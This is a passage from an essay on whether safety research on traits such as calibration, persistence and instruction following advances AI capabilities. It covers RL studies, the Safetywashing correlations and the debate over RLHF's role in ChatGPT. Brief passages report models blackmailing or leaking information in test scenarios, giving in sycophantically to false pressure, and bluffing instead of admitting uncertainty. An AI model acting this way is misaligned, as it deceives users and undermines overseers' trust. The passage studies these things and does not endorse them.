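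The proof doesn't settle the dispute, because it treats the strategies and their success rates as fixed. It doesn't cover a model that gets better at carrying out a strategy or combines two strategies. The trade-off also disappears if one strategy does at least as well as the others on every problem.

### Training that extends a model's reach

The best evidence against the release view comes from multi-step tasks. Yue and colleagues suggested that models might learn more from repeated interaction with an environment, and several teams have since tested this.

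In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a search tool and questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the model solved 77 of 100 before reinforcement learning and 81 after. It gained five questions and lost one, which could easily be chance. On maths problems without the tool, it solved 84 both before and after. A version trained to imitate worked examples of the same training questions solved only 73 of the search questions, so practice with feedback seems to have taught the model something that the examples did not.

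The differences are larger in two other papers. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal conditions that a program's results must meet. With up to 256 attempts at each of about 300 problems, the model could solve 33 only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. The gap fell from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so more attempts might have narrowed it further. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its starting model did in sixteen. Sixteen is a small number, since the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found sometimes took hundreds of attempts.

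The length of training may also matter. *AuXSpec* notes that ProRL, a 2025 project, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can do most where the starting model is weak. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a short run mostly taught a model the expected answer format. Even with scoring that was lenient about format, another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, a modest gain in reasoning.

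*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) investigates the source of such gains. The trained agents beat the starting models at every number of attempts tested. But when both versions of Qwen3-4B faced the same situation, the trained one chose the better next step in only 46.8% of cases in a programming task and 42.8% in a grid game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, the trained agent chose better in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases, and it went on to finish the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. Its advantage was in recovering from errors, and that advantage shrank or reversed when the agent had few turns to recover.

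Most of the trained agent's individual actions were fairly probable under the starting model, but whole successful runs were much more probable under the trained model. This can happen because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose a job needs 30 good choices in a row, and a model makes each one with probability 0.7. It finishes about once in 44,000 attempts. If training raises the probability to 0.95, it finishes about once in five, and pass@256 for the whole job rises from under 1% to almost 100%. Training can therefore create the ability to do the whole job by releasing ability the model already had at each step.

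Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found conditions under which each side is right. They pre-trained small models on artificial maths problems that took 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length. On longer problems it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, provided the problems used for reinforcement learning were only slightly too long for the model (11 to 14 operations).

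Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, training can amplify them. If it has the separate skills but almost never combines them, training may teach the combination. If it lacks the skills, it first has to learn them some other way. But in Qu's experiments, models that reliably carried out every component still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution during training, because they earned no reward. A modest number of worked examples that combined the skills fixed this. *Select and Improve* (2026) similarly found that models learned to solve chains of three to five problems only if they had earlier seen examples with two.

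### Learning when to use a skill

Other evidence comes from giving a base model only part of what training adds. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in reasoning models' work into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal state that made it produce such a step. The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever it and the trained model predicted different next words, a classifier built from the trained model picked a kind of step, and the researchers steered the base model towards it.

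For four models that had learned through reinforcement learning alone, steering only 5% to 12% of the base model's tokens recovered about 76% of the gap in accuracy between the base and trained versions. On GSM8K, the largest base model scored 69.5% without steering, 95.5% with it and 97.2% after training. The same method recovered only about 11% of the gap for models that had learned at least partly by imitating another model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, and that imitation can add new ones. Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger model widened the range of problems a model could solve.

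Recovery depends heavily on timing. When the researchers chose the kind of step at random, recovery in two of the models fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The trained model supplied the timing, and the researchers had fitted the steering directions to its word choices. So the experiment is good evidence that the base model had most of the separate skills, but it doesn't show that the base model could organise them unaided.

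In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler version on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two disagreed about the most likely next token, which was about 4% of the time. This raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

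The trained model began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. That one word recovered about a third of the gain from training, which looks like plain elicitation. The trained model also wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But none of the fixed rules the researchers tried for inserting such words matched the benefit of the trained model's own choices later in the answer, so reconsidering helps a model little unless it does so in the right places.

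### Four habits in a number game

If training mostly strengthens habits that a model already has, models with different habits should gain differently from the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

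Two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, received the same reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, while Llama's did not. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

To find out why, the researchers used another language model to count four habits in the answers:

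- verification, or checking an intermediate result
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four habits much more often than Llama. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters seldom backtracked. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that appears in successful attempts, so it cannot reward backtracking in a model that never backtracks.

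The researchers then briefly fine-tuned Llama, before reinforcement learning, on solutions to Countdown games that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits. Llama improved as much as Qwen or more when these examples included backtracking. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification while the other two faded, so it seems to have kept the habits that helped in this game.

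The habits shown in the examples must have made Llama's later training effective. Examples with the right habits and wrong answers worked just as well as examples with right answers, and Llama can't have learned the solutions to Countdown games from wrong answers. Extra room to think doesn't explain the improvement either. Llama scored roughly 30% to 35%, no better than usual, after examples with an empty space for reasoning or with filler as long as real reasoning.

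Examples from the game might have taught Llama something specific to Countdown, so the researchers also selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits and had a model rewrite the pages as questions with reasoning and answers. They pre-trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of this text, and it then improved about as much as Qwen. A control version, trained on the same amount of mathematical text with few signs of the habits, improved little.

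These experiments are strong evidence that the habits caused the difference, because the researchers added them deliberately and ruled out the obvious alternative explanations. But the experiments used only two small models, and the reinforcement learning took place in a game that rewards trying combinations until one works. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other habits.

### Forcing a model to continue

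Researchers can also impose a habit while a model is working. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for 26 minutes on 16 chips, using 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Whenever the resulting model tried to stop reasoning, they could block the stop and add the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two Rs in "raspberry". After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

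On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the original model solved 8. The fine-tuned model solved 15, and 17 when the researchers made it continue by adding "Wait". Its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 56.6% to 59.6%. The gains levelled off after about six uses of "Wait", and too many sent the model into loops. Most of the improvement on AIME came from the fine-tuning, which may have taught new methods as well as habits, since the model was imitating a stronger one. Only 53.6% of the training solutions were correct, which fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that useful habits don't have to come with right answers.

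Later studies found the effect of "Wait" less dependable. According to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), one model's score rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. Most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came from comparing full answers with ones the researchers had cut short. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed length limit used more tokens when pushed to continue, but didn't regain the benefits of longer reasoning.

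### Whether the exemption holds

The exemption fails where reinforcement learning lets a model complete tasks it had almost no chance of completing before, because the training has then added an ability. It is easier to defend where training only makes existing solutions more likely. A defender could argue that a model that is right once in 20 attempts could already solve the problem, so studying its habits adds no ability.

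But users and rival companies can use an ability only once someone has released it. If a model is right 5% of the time, a company with a reliable way to check answers needs 20 attempts on average to get a solution. If training raises that rate to 95%, the company needs about one attempt, and its costs fall almost twentyfold. A user who can't check the answers goes from no usable answer to a good one. A competitor choosing between the two models would hardly care that they have the same pass@100.

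Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability supports the same conclusion. It requires a model to succeed reliably under some suitable condition, and one success in 20 is not reliable. If a simple prompt makes the model reliable, the model already had the ability. Starting a response with "Alright" is that kind of prompt, but it left most of the gain on AIME unexplained. The rest depended on the trained model's choices about what to write at particular points, which the base model didn't make by itself.

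A narrower exemption is more defensible, because some research on released ability gives a developer little to use. Venhoff and colleagues' steered models need a trained model to guide them and usually do worse than it. The finding that base models catch up after hundreds of attempts doesn't by itself raise any model's score. The substitution method from Zhang, Lu and colleagues also runs both the base and trained models at every step, although it solved more problems than the trained model when each had 256 attempts (67.5% against 61.4%).

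Research on what makes later training work is much harder to exempt from the capability label. Gandhi and colleagues studied how dispositions affect learning by asking why one model improved and another didn't, and their answer included a recipe that roughly doubled the weaker model's performance. The controlled study by Zhang, Neubig and Yue ends with advice to train on problems that a model fails at first but solves within several attempts. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) uses a model's failures in reinforcement learning to select a small set of texts for further pre-training. After reinforcement learning, models prepared this way did consistently better than models trained on the same amount of text sampled from the same sources.

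In these cases, it makes little difference whether the habit counts as an ability when the model first acquires it. Llama could learn to backtrack by training on solutions that were all wrong, which taught it no correct answers. Its performance improved later, when reinforcement learning rewarded successful backtracking.

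## Do these traits improve by themselves as models get stronger?

Researchers can check whether a trait improves as models get stronger more easily than they can settle whether it is an ability or a habit. If it does improve, safety researchers have less reason to work on it, because it will improve without them. The four mixed traits differ here. Stronger models tend to give answers that people prefer. Their calibration improves by one measure and hardly changes by another, and they don't reliably bluff less. There is almost no evidence on whether they become more persistent.

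### A measurement in place of an argument

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this check to define AI safety research as research whose goals are empirically separable from general gains in capability. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For example, a company might train a larger model, see its score on a truthfulness test rise, and advertise the rise as safety progress.

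The proposal would avoid much of the dispute over labels. Someone who defends research on instruction following because it concerns what models tend to do, rather than what they can do, would have to show that instruction-following scores don't simply rise with general ability. Ren and colleagues list verbal arguments for and against most areas of safety research and call them all dubious, because they found that the arguments predicted the measurements poorly.

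To measure general ability, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests, including MMLU and the school maths problems of GSM8K. They rescaled each test so that its scores had the same average and spread, and then combined the 12 results into one score for each model:

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first test, w₁ is the weight of that test, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. Principal component analysis chooses the weights that spread the models' combined scores as far apart as possible, whereas a plain average would weight every test equally. The resulting combination is the first principal component. A test gets a larger weight if it ranks the models much as the other tests do.

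This one score captured 70.8% of the variation in the results, about what we would expect from tests this closely correlated. If every pair of 12 tests had the same correlation r, the first component would capture (1 + 11r)/12 of the variation. The average correlation was 0.675, which gives 70%.

The last step compares the ranking of the models by ability with their ranking on a safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation:

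ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the safety test. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings −100%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of two American admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT.

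### The results for these traits

About half of the safety tests correlated highly with general ability. The table lists those closest to the mixed traits. Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that a higher score always means better behaviour.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation, as graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
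| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Brier score | Calibration and refinement together | 95.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Calibration alone | 20.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

The two calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on MMLU, not with the combined ability score. The other tests measure the mixed traits only loosely. People may prefer an answer in Chatbot Arena because it follows their instructions or because it is better informed. TruthfulQA rewards correct answers to misleading questions, which is not the same as admitting doubt. Ren and colleagues conclude that TruthfulQA mostly measures accuracy. On the later MASK benchmark, honesty tended to fall as training compute rose.

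Whether calibration appears to improve as models get stronger depends on the metric. The RMS calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so it leaves out the refinement part of the Brier score. Refinement improves with accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that always states the same confidence has a Brier score of 0.24 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend the RMS error. But refinement also reflects most of the skill, so the RMS error makes calibration look separable from ability partly by leaving that skill out.

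Results on ethics tests were similarly split. A test of whether models recognise ordinary moral norms had a correlation of 82.2% with general ability, while a test of how ruthlessly they behave in text adventure games had one of −49.9%. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores may rise with ability on tests of knowledge but not on tests of propensities. That distinction is close to the one between capabilities and dispositions, but they warn against relying on it without measuring each case.

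These correlations are imprecise. For a correlation of 20% across 26 models, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −20% to 55%, which extends well past the 40% threshold. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several models came from the same families.

### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and few later analyses have repeated it. The broadest, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), reports results for 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to ability tests than to other tests in their own category, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship with ability was negative. The findings held in separate analyses of models from before and after October 2024. This supports the general claim in *Safetywashing*, but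 none of the seven safety categories corresponds to a mixed trait.

Desai and colleagues also found that a test's scoring format affects how it ranks models. In one analysis, tests with the same format tended to rank models alike, and format mattered about twice as much as whether the tests were meant to measure the same thing. Some of the correlation between TruthfulQA scores and ability may therefore come from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice format, which several of the ability tests share.

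It is also unclear whether a single score can represent general ability. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), one analysis of benchmark results found that a single factor explained 72% of the variance the tests shared, while another found eight factors across 44 benchmarks. If there are several kinds of ability, a trait could be separable from one and closely tied to another.

The result for people's preferences has held up. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated the ability of 782 models from public benchmark scores. For the 69 models that also had a rank on LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, the correlation between estimated ability and users' preferences was 70%.

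Bluffing follows ability much less closely. Jackson and colleagues take the questions a model failed to answer correctly and define its hallucination rate as the share it answered wrongly, instead of declining or answering in part. In 2025, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy on their test, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right and had a hallucination rate of 26%.

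Among the leading models of autumn 2026, the most accurate is again not the one with the lowest hallucination rate. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of that test, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Earlier in the year, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with a rate of 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so a low rate doesn't show that a model is strong. These are comparisons of individual models, and the correlation between accuracy and hallucination rate across all models could still be moderate.

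*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested calibration by asking 15 models to state their confidence on 200 questions. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer generally did better, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always improve on older ones. The benchmark used the Brier score, which in 2024 had correlated almost perfectly with accuracy. One likely reason for the difference is that the models put their confidence into words, so their scores also depend on how they habitually report it.

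### Sycophancy

The finding that stronger models are more sycophantic matters for honesty about uncertainty, because a model that repeats the user's view does not express its own uncertainty. Perez and colleagues had also found that larger models more often repeat the answer a user prefers, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. But in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about their paper, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) did not expect the correlation to last. They noted that TruthfulQA scores had been less closely tied to scale among weaker models, and predicted that sycophancy would change in the same way.

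Later results are mixed. In *SycoPhantasy* (2026), which had small models score pictures of fantasy characters, sycophancy fell as models got larger (a correlation of −0.96 with the logarithm of size). But *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in to false pressure in 18% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 13%, though GPT-4.1 already agreed so often that it had little room to give in further.

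*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) suggests why the direction varies. When the researchers added misleading hints to 100 hard maths problems, GPT-5.1 was sycophantic on 8 and the much older GPT-3.5 on none. On an easier set of questions, GPT-3.5 was sycophantic 24% to 32% of the time. Justifying a wrong answer to a hard problem takes skill that GPT-3.5 lacked. More ability can therefore help a model either resist a false hint or rationalise it.

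### Agents

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that whether agent safety scores rise with capability depends on the metric, as it does for calibration. In one test, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's work shows unsafe behaviour. Models with higher MMLU scores had better balanced accuracy (a correlation of 71%), which counts safe and unsafe records equally. But they were hardly better at recognising safe records (16%). The second correlation was 85% for the first nine models, so a small sample would have led to the opposite conclusion.

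The researchers also put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Across 21 models, those that scored higher on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −44%. When the researchers expanded the set to 40 models, including newer ones, the correlation was −16%, though the change could be due to chance. Among models from the same developer, the correlation averaged −14%. Models of similar ability from different developers differed in safety, which suggests that safety depends on developers' choices as well as on ability.

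None of these studies tests whether persistence correlates with general ability, but strong models still stop early. When GPT-5.6 Sol's final answer failed in tests by Liu and colleagues, the model had typically left 8.7% of its permitted tool calls unused on the shortest tasks and 53.9% on the longest.

### What a correlation can't show

A correlation across models doesn't show what happens when someone changes one of them. shash42, a commenter on the forum post, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and that their developers may have applied more safety research to them. Ability and safety would then rise together even if neither caused the other. The correlation for weapons safety was strongly negative in 2024, but it could turn positive if developers started removing knowledge about weapons from their strongest models. Someone could also lower a test's correlation by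 choosing which models to include.

adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models and tests. They are meant as a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow. adamk also suggested comparing only models that developers had trained in similar ways, which would remove some of the confounding.

Experiments show that these traits usually improve as models get stronger, but can also improve without a stronger model. Across models, the Brier score correlates almost perfectly with accuracy, yet relabelling one model's confidence improves its Brier score without changing any of its answers. People usually prefer stronger models, but they preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 over 100 times its size. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model with 4 billion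 parameters can match leading models in calibration, with far less computation than it would take to match their accuracy.

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) looked for causal links between capabilities using benchmark scores. After controlling for the base model each system came from, they inferred a hierarchy in which general problem-solving affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning. If that is right, research that improves instruction following should also improve maths. However, when Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu to obey constraints, it followed instructions much better but its maths score fell slightly.

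Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked whether the slope matters more than the correlation. For an ordinary correlation,

slope = correlation × (spread of safety scores / spread of ability scores)

A high correlation with ability is weak evidence on its own that a trait will improve enough to matter. For example, two safety tests could both have a 90% correlation with ability, but models might score between 20 and 80 on the first and between 50 and 53 on the second. A company with a stronger model could advertise a large gain on the first test but not on the second, where a safety method that added ten points would stand out. adamk agreed that the spread of scores was a more natural way to make this point, and explained that the paper focused on correlations to have one standard measure for every test.

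### Improvement that comes too late

The forum post advises safety researchers to leave traits that improve as models get stronger to capability researchers, since those problems will shrink anyway. This is risky if a trait improves on average but still fails where people need it most. Users are least able to spot mistakes on hard questions, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' overconfidence grew as questions got harder, even though models were more confident when they were more accurate.

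*HalluWorld* (2026) reports a similar pattern in honesty about uncertainty. In its tests on long records of command-line work, reasoning models made things up in 6% to 21% of answers, compared with 26% to 57% for standard models. GPT-5.5 was right 94.1% of the time overall. But when the record didn't contain the answer, so that the right reply was "cannot determine", even the best models were right only 76.9% of the time. adamk and colleagues concede that a test may correlate highly with ability because it fails to capture the safety property and the ways that property could diverge from ability.

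### Why a low correlation doesn't make research harmless

A low correlation between a trait and ability means that more able models don't reliably have more of the trait. The dispute over capability work is instead about whether improving the trait lets models do more. Knowledge of dangerous biology illustrates the difference. On the test that Ren and colleagues used, where knowing less counts as safer, the correlation with ability was −87.5%. By their standard, preventing models from acquiring that knowledge is therefore a separable safety goal. But a study of how models acquire it could also help someone build a model that knows more.

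Persistence could pass the test just as easily. All 12 ability tests consist of separate questions, so the two agents given the payroll job could have the same ability score even though only one finishes the job. If many models differed in this way, persistence would not correlate with the ability score. A method that made the first agent keep going would still let it complete work it now abandons.

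Ren and colleagues could reply that they ask for more than a low correlation. They want research to improve safety more than it improves other properties, and a method that mainly helped agents finish jobs would not meet that standard. But applying the standard requires training a model on the trait and measuring what else it can then do. Ranking existing models, however many are included, can't show this.

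## Did research on instruction following speed up AI progress?

Past research gives some evidence of what studying a trait allows people to build. The best test case is RLHF, which safety researchers developed partly to find out whether people could train AI to do what they want. It became a standard step in making commercial chatbots.

Research on instruction following almost certainly sped up AI progress somewhat, because it made models more useful and easier to sell. People disagree about how much. Their guesses range from a few days, for one leading researcher's contribution, to 16 weeks, for the release of ChatGPT. The size of the speedup depends mainly on how soon someone else would have developed the technique and how much of the later progress required it.

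### What RLHF was meant to do

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. Since 2015 he had thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He also expected simple versions of this to have problems, because people can't easily judge an action's consequences, and because an AI might behave well in training and then turn on its overseers too quickly for them to react.

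Christiano wanted to work on more elaborate methods that might address these problems, such as having AI systems help people with the judging. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper flaws. RLHF was meant to show that the basic version worked. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a team in 2018 to apply it to language models, and a follow-up project refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Other colleagues then put it into production, which led to InstructGPT.

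Christiano argues that we should expect safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities to be a small part of the total, unless the details of a case show otherwise. They are a small part of the field, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and extra effort in a crowded field brings diminishing returns. He adds that RLHF was not very important commercially in early 2023, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well. RLHF would matter more over time, he argues, but by then other people would have developed it.

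He also argues that the work made further safety research possible. It is hard to interest people in a method's deeper problems, or to test predictions about how it will fail, before anyone has built it. Several more ambitious proposals, including one in which AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques for learning from an expensive overseer.

Christiano doubts that holding back RLHF would have gained much useful time. He argues that if developers leave models clumsy, people underestimate them for longer, and progress is faster and more abrupt once people realize what the models can do. He compares the strategy to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones.

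### Whether it was coming anyway

In response to the argument that RLHF was inevitable, one commenter said the safety researchers' work was neutral at best if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful because it advanced capabilities if they wouldn't have.

In his reply, also preserved in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano rejected both halves of the commenter's argument. He replied that doing something sooner or differently matters even if it was bound to happen, and he thinks most science and engineering has its effect this way. By the commenter's reasoning, he said, scaling up language models would also have been neutral, since someone was going to do it. He also argued that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits, and that nearly everything has some harmful effects.

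But if RLHF arriving sooner matters for its benefits, it also matters for its harms. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar complaint in the discussion. He recalled people who worked on RLHF telling him that the work probably wouldn't happen without them, and argued that they could therefore hardly excuse its side effects by saying that others would have done it. He also pointed out that no capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT came out. He set Anthropic aside because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

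Christiano answered that his team had worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, and that companies would have turned to it once it did. He believed that a team led by John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, had built ChatGPT, and he expected that Schulman would have found RLHF or an equally good method anyway. Habryka thought Schulman cared enough about safety that he would have dropped the idea if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation.

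The absence of rival RLHF teams is some evidence for Habryka's view, though few companies at the time had a model good enough to be worth tuning. For instruction following in general, Christiano's case is stronger. Several groups published instruction-tuning methods at about the same time as InstructGPT, and such tuning is an obvious thing to try with a base model. So the safety researchers may have sped up the arrival of RLHF much more than that of instruction following.

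### The method or the chat window

The dispute about ChatGPT matters because the public first encountered RLHF through ChatGPT. Habryka quoted a Reuters report that it had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. He attributed most of its success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference from GPT-3.

Christiano disagreed. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users and had made it easy to reach, when few people realised how good language models had become. He also thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. The underlying model had also improved greatly since GPT-3. OpenAI's launch announcement provides some support for both views, since it credits RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" and mentions the accessible interface.

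Two models that OpenAI had offered to developers allow a rough comparison of training methods. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning on a model of human preferences. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. Neither model caused anything like the excitement over ChatGPT, although text-davinci-003 had only a few days to attract attention before ChatGPT came out. One commenter found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue than text-davinci-002, and another found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003, but with a worse interface.

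OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data, which would weaken this comparison. A commenter also noted that some people use "RLHF" for any training in which human ratings serve as the reward, which would include the method behind text-davinci-002. In that sense both models had RLHF, so a small difference between them doesn't show how either would have done without it.

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka took this as evidence for his side. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had tuned Sydney on example conversations without RLHF. If he was right, the result was a product that Habryka called "economically unviable". Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the tuning badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, but text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, and they had not been through RLHF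 either.

Another suggestion in the thread, which could reconcile the two sides, is that RLHF may add little to a model's good answers but do more to prevent bad ones. Companies care a great deal about bad answers when deciding whether to launch a chatbot. If the suggestion is right, benchmarks of average quality would understate RLHF's commercial value, and preventing bad answers, the part of RLHF closest to safety, would have done the most to bring in money.

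In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist who writes about technology, argues that alignment techniques in general speed up progress toward superhuman AI. They keep increasingly powerful systems acceptable to customers, governments and the media, which attracts money and talent. He thinks the main danger is the power such systems would give anyone who had them, including armies or criminals who retrained them. On that view, making the commercial version obedient doesn't make up for superhuman AI arriving sooner.

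The argument is awkward for Nielsen, however, because he says that society already gives companies strong incentives to make their systems behave well. If so, companies would have found a way to control their chatbots without help from safety researchers, soon after they needed one. The more valuable the technique, the less likely it is that it depended on people who developed it for another reason.

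### Weeks or months

In the same thread, Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had led to the equivalent of $10 billion in additional AI investment. Christiano at first thought this unreasonable, but the two had different figures in mind for total AI investment. Habryka put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that.

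They still disagreed about how much the money would speed up AI progress. Christiano thought that an increase of this size in a single year would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by less than a week. He guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole would bring it forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16. Habryka expected the new money to go more directly into AGI than most AI investment does, and he thought it possible that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

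Those figures are for the release of ChatGPT. Estimating the effect of the research also requires knowing how much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF, which Habryka put at half or more, and how much later RLHF would have come without the safety researchers. Christiano later estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two numbers are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

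A simple model shows where the disagreement comes from. Let T be how much earlier the technique arrived because of the research, and s the share of AI progress that depends on having it. Without the technique, progress runs at 1 − s of its usual speed, so a period T without it leaves the field behind by

s × T

and powerful AI arrives that much later. Suppose that RLHF would otherwise have come a year later, and that 5% of progress during that year depended on it. The research then brought powerful AI forward by 0.05 × 365, or about 18 days. Other assumptions give very different answers.

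| Share of progress that depends on RLHF | Arrived 6 months earlier | 1 year earlier | 2 years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 4 days | 7 days |
| 5% | 9 days | 18 days | 37 days |
| 20% | 37 days | 73 days | 146 days |

Someone who thinks companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway, and that the chat window was what mattered, will choose a figure near the top left. Someone who thinks only safety researchers were working on RLHF, and that no chatbot could have gone on sale without it, will choose one near the bottom right. None of the figures is based on measurement. They range from a delay too short to notice to almost five months, which is a long time for anyone trying to pass a law before the next generation of models.

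The timing also matters. RLHF can't have affected AI companies' income much in 2018, when they had few products to sell. If it would have arrived anyway by 2022, when chatbots became a business, then having it several years early may have done little for capabilities. And if Christiano is right that slower progress early on leads to faster progress later, some of the delay from holding RLHF back would have been made up. If two-thirds of it were made up, the 18 days would shrink to six.

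So far the model counts only the harm. Let g be the share of safety progress that depends on RLHF. Having it earlier gives safety researchers an extra g × T of progress but costs them s × T of time before powerful AI arrives, so on balance they gain

(g − s) × T

With a year's head start and s at 5%, they come out about 55 days ahead if g is 20%, and 11 days behind if g is 2%. The length of the head start affects the size of the gain or loss, but not which one it is. The argument that RLHF was coming anyway can therefore show that the research did little harm, but not that it did any good, which depends on whether safety work needed RLHF more than the rest of the field did.

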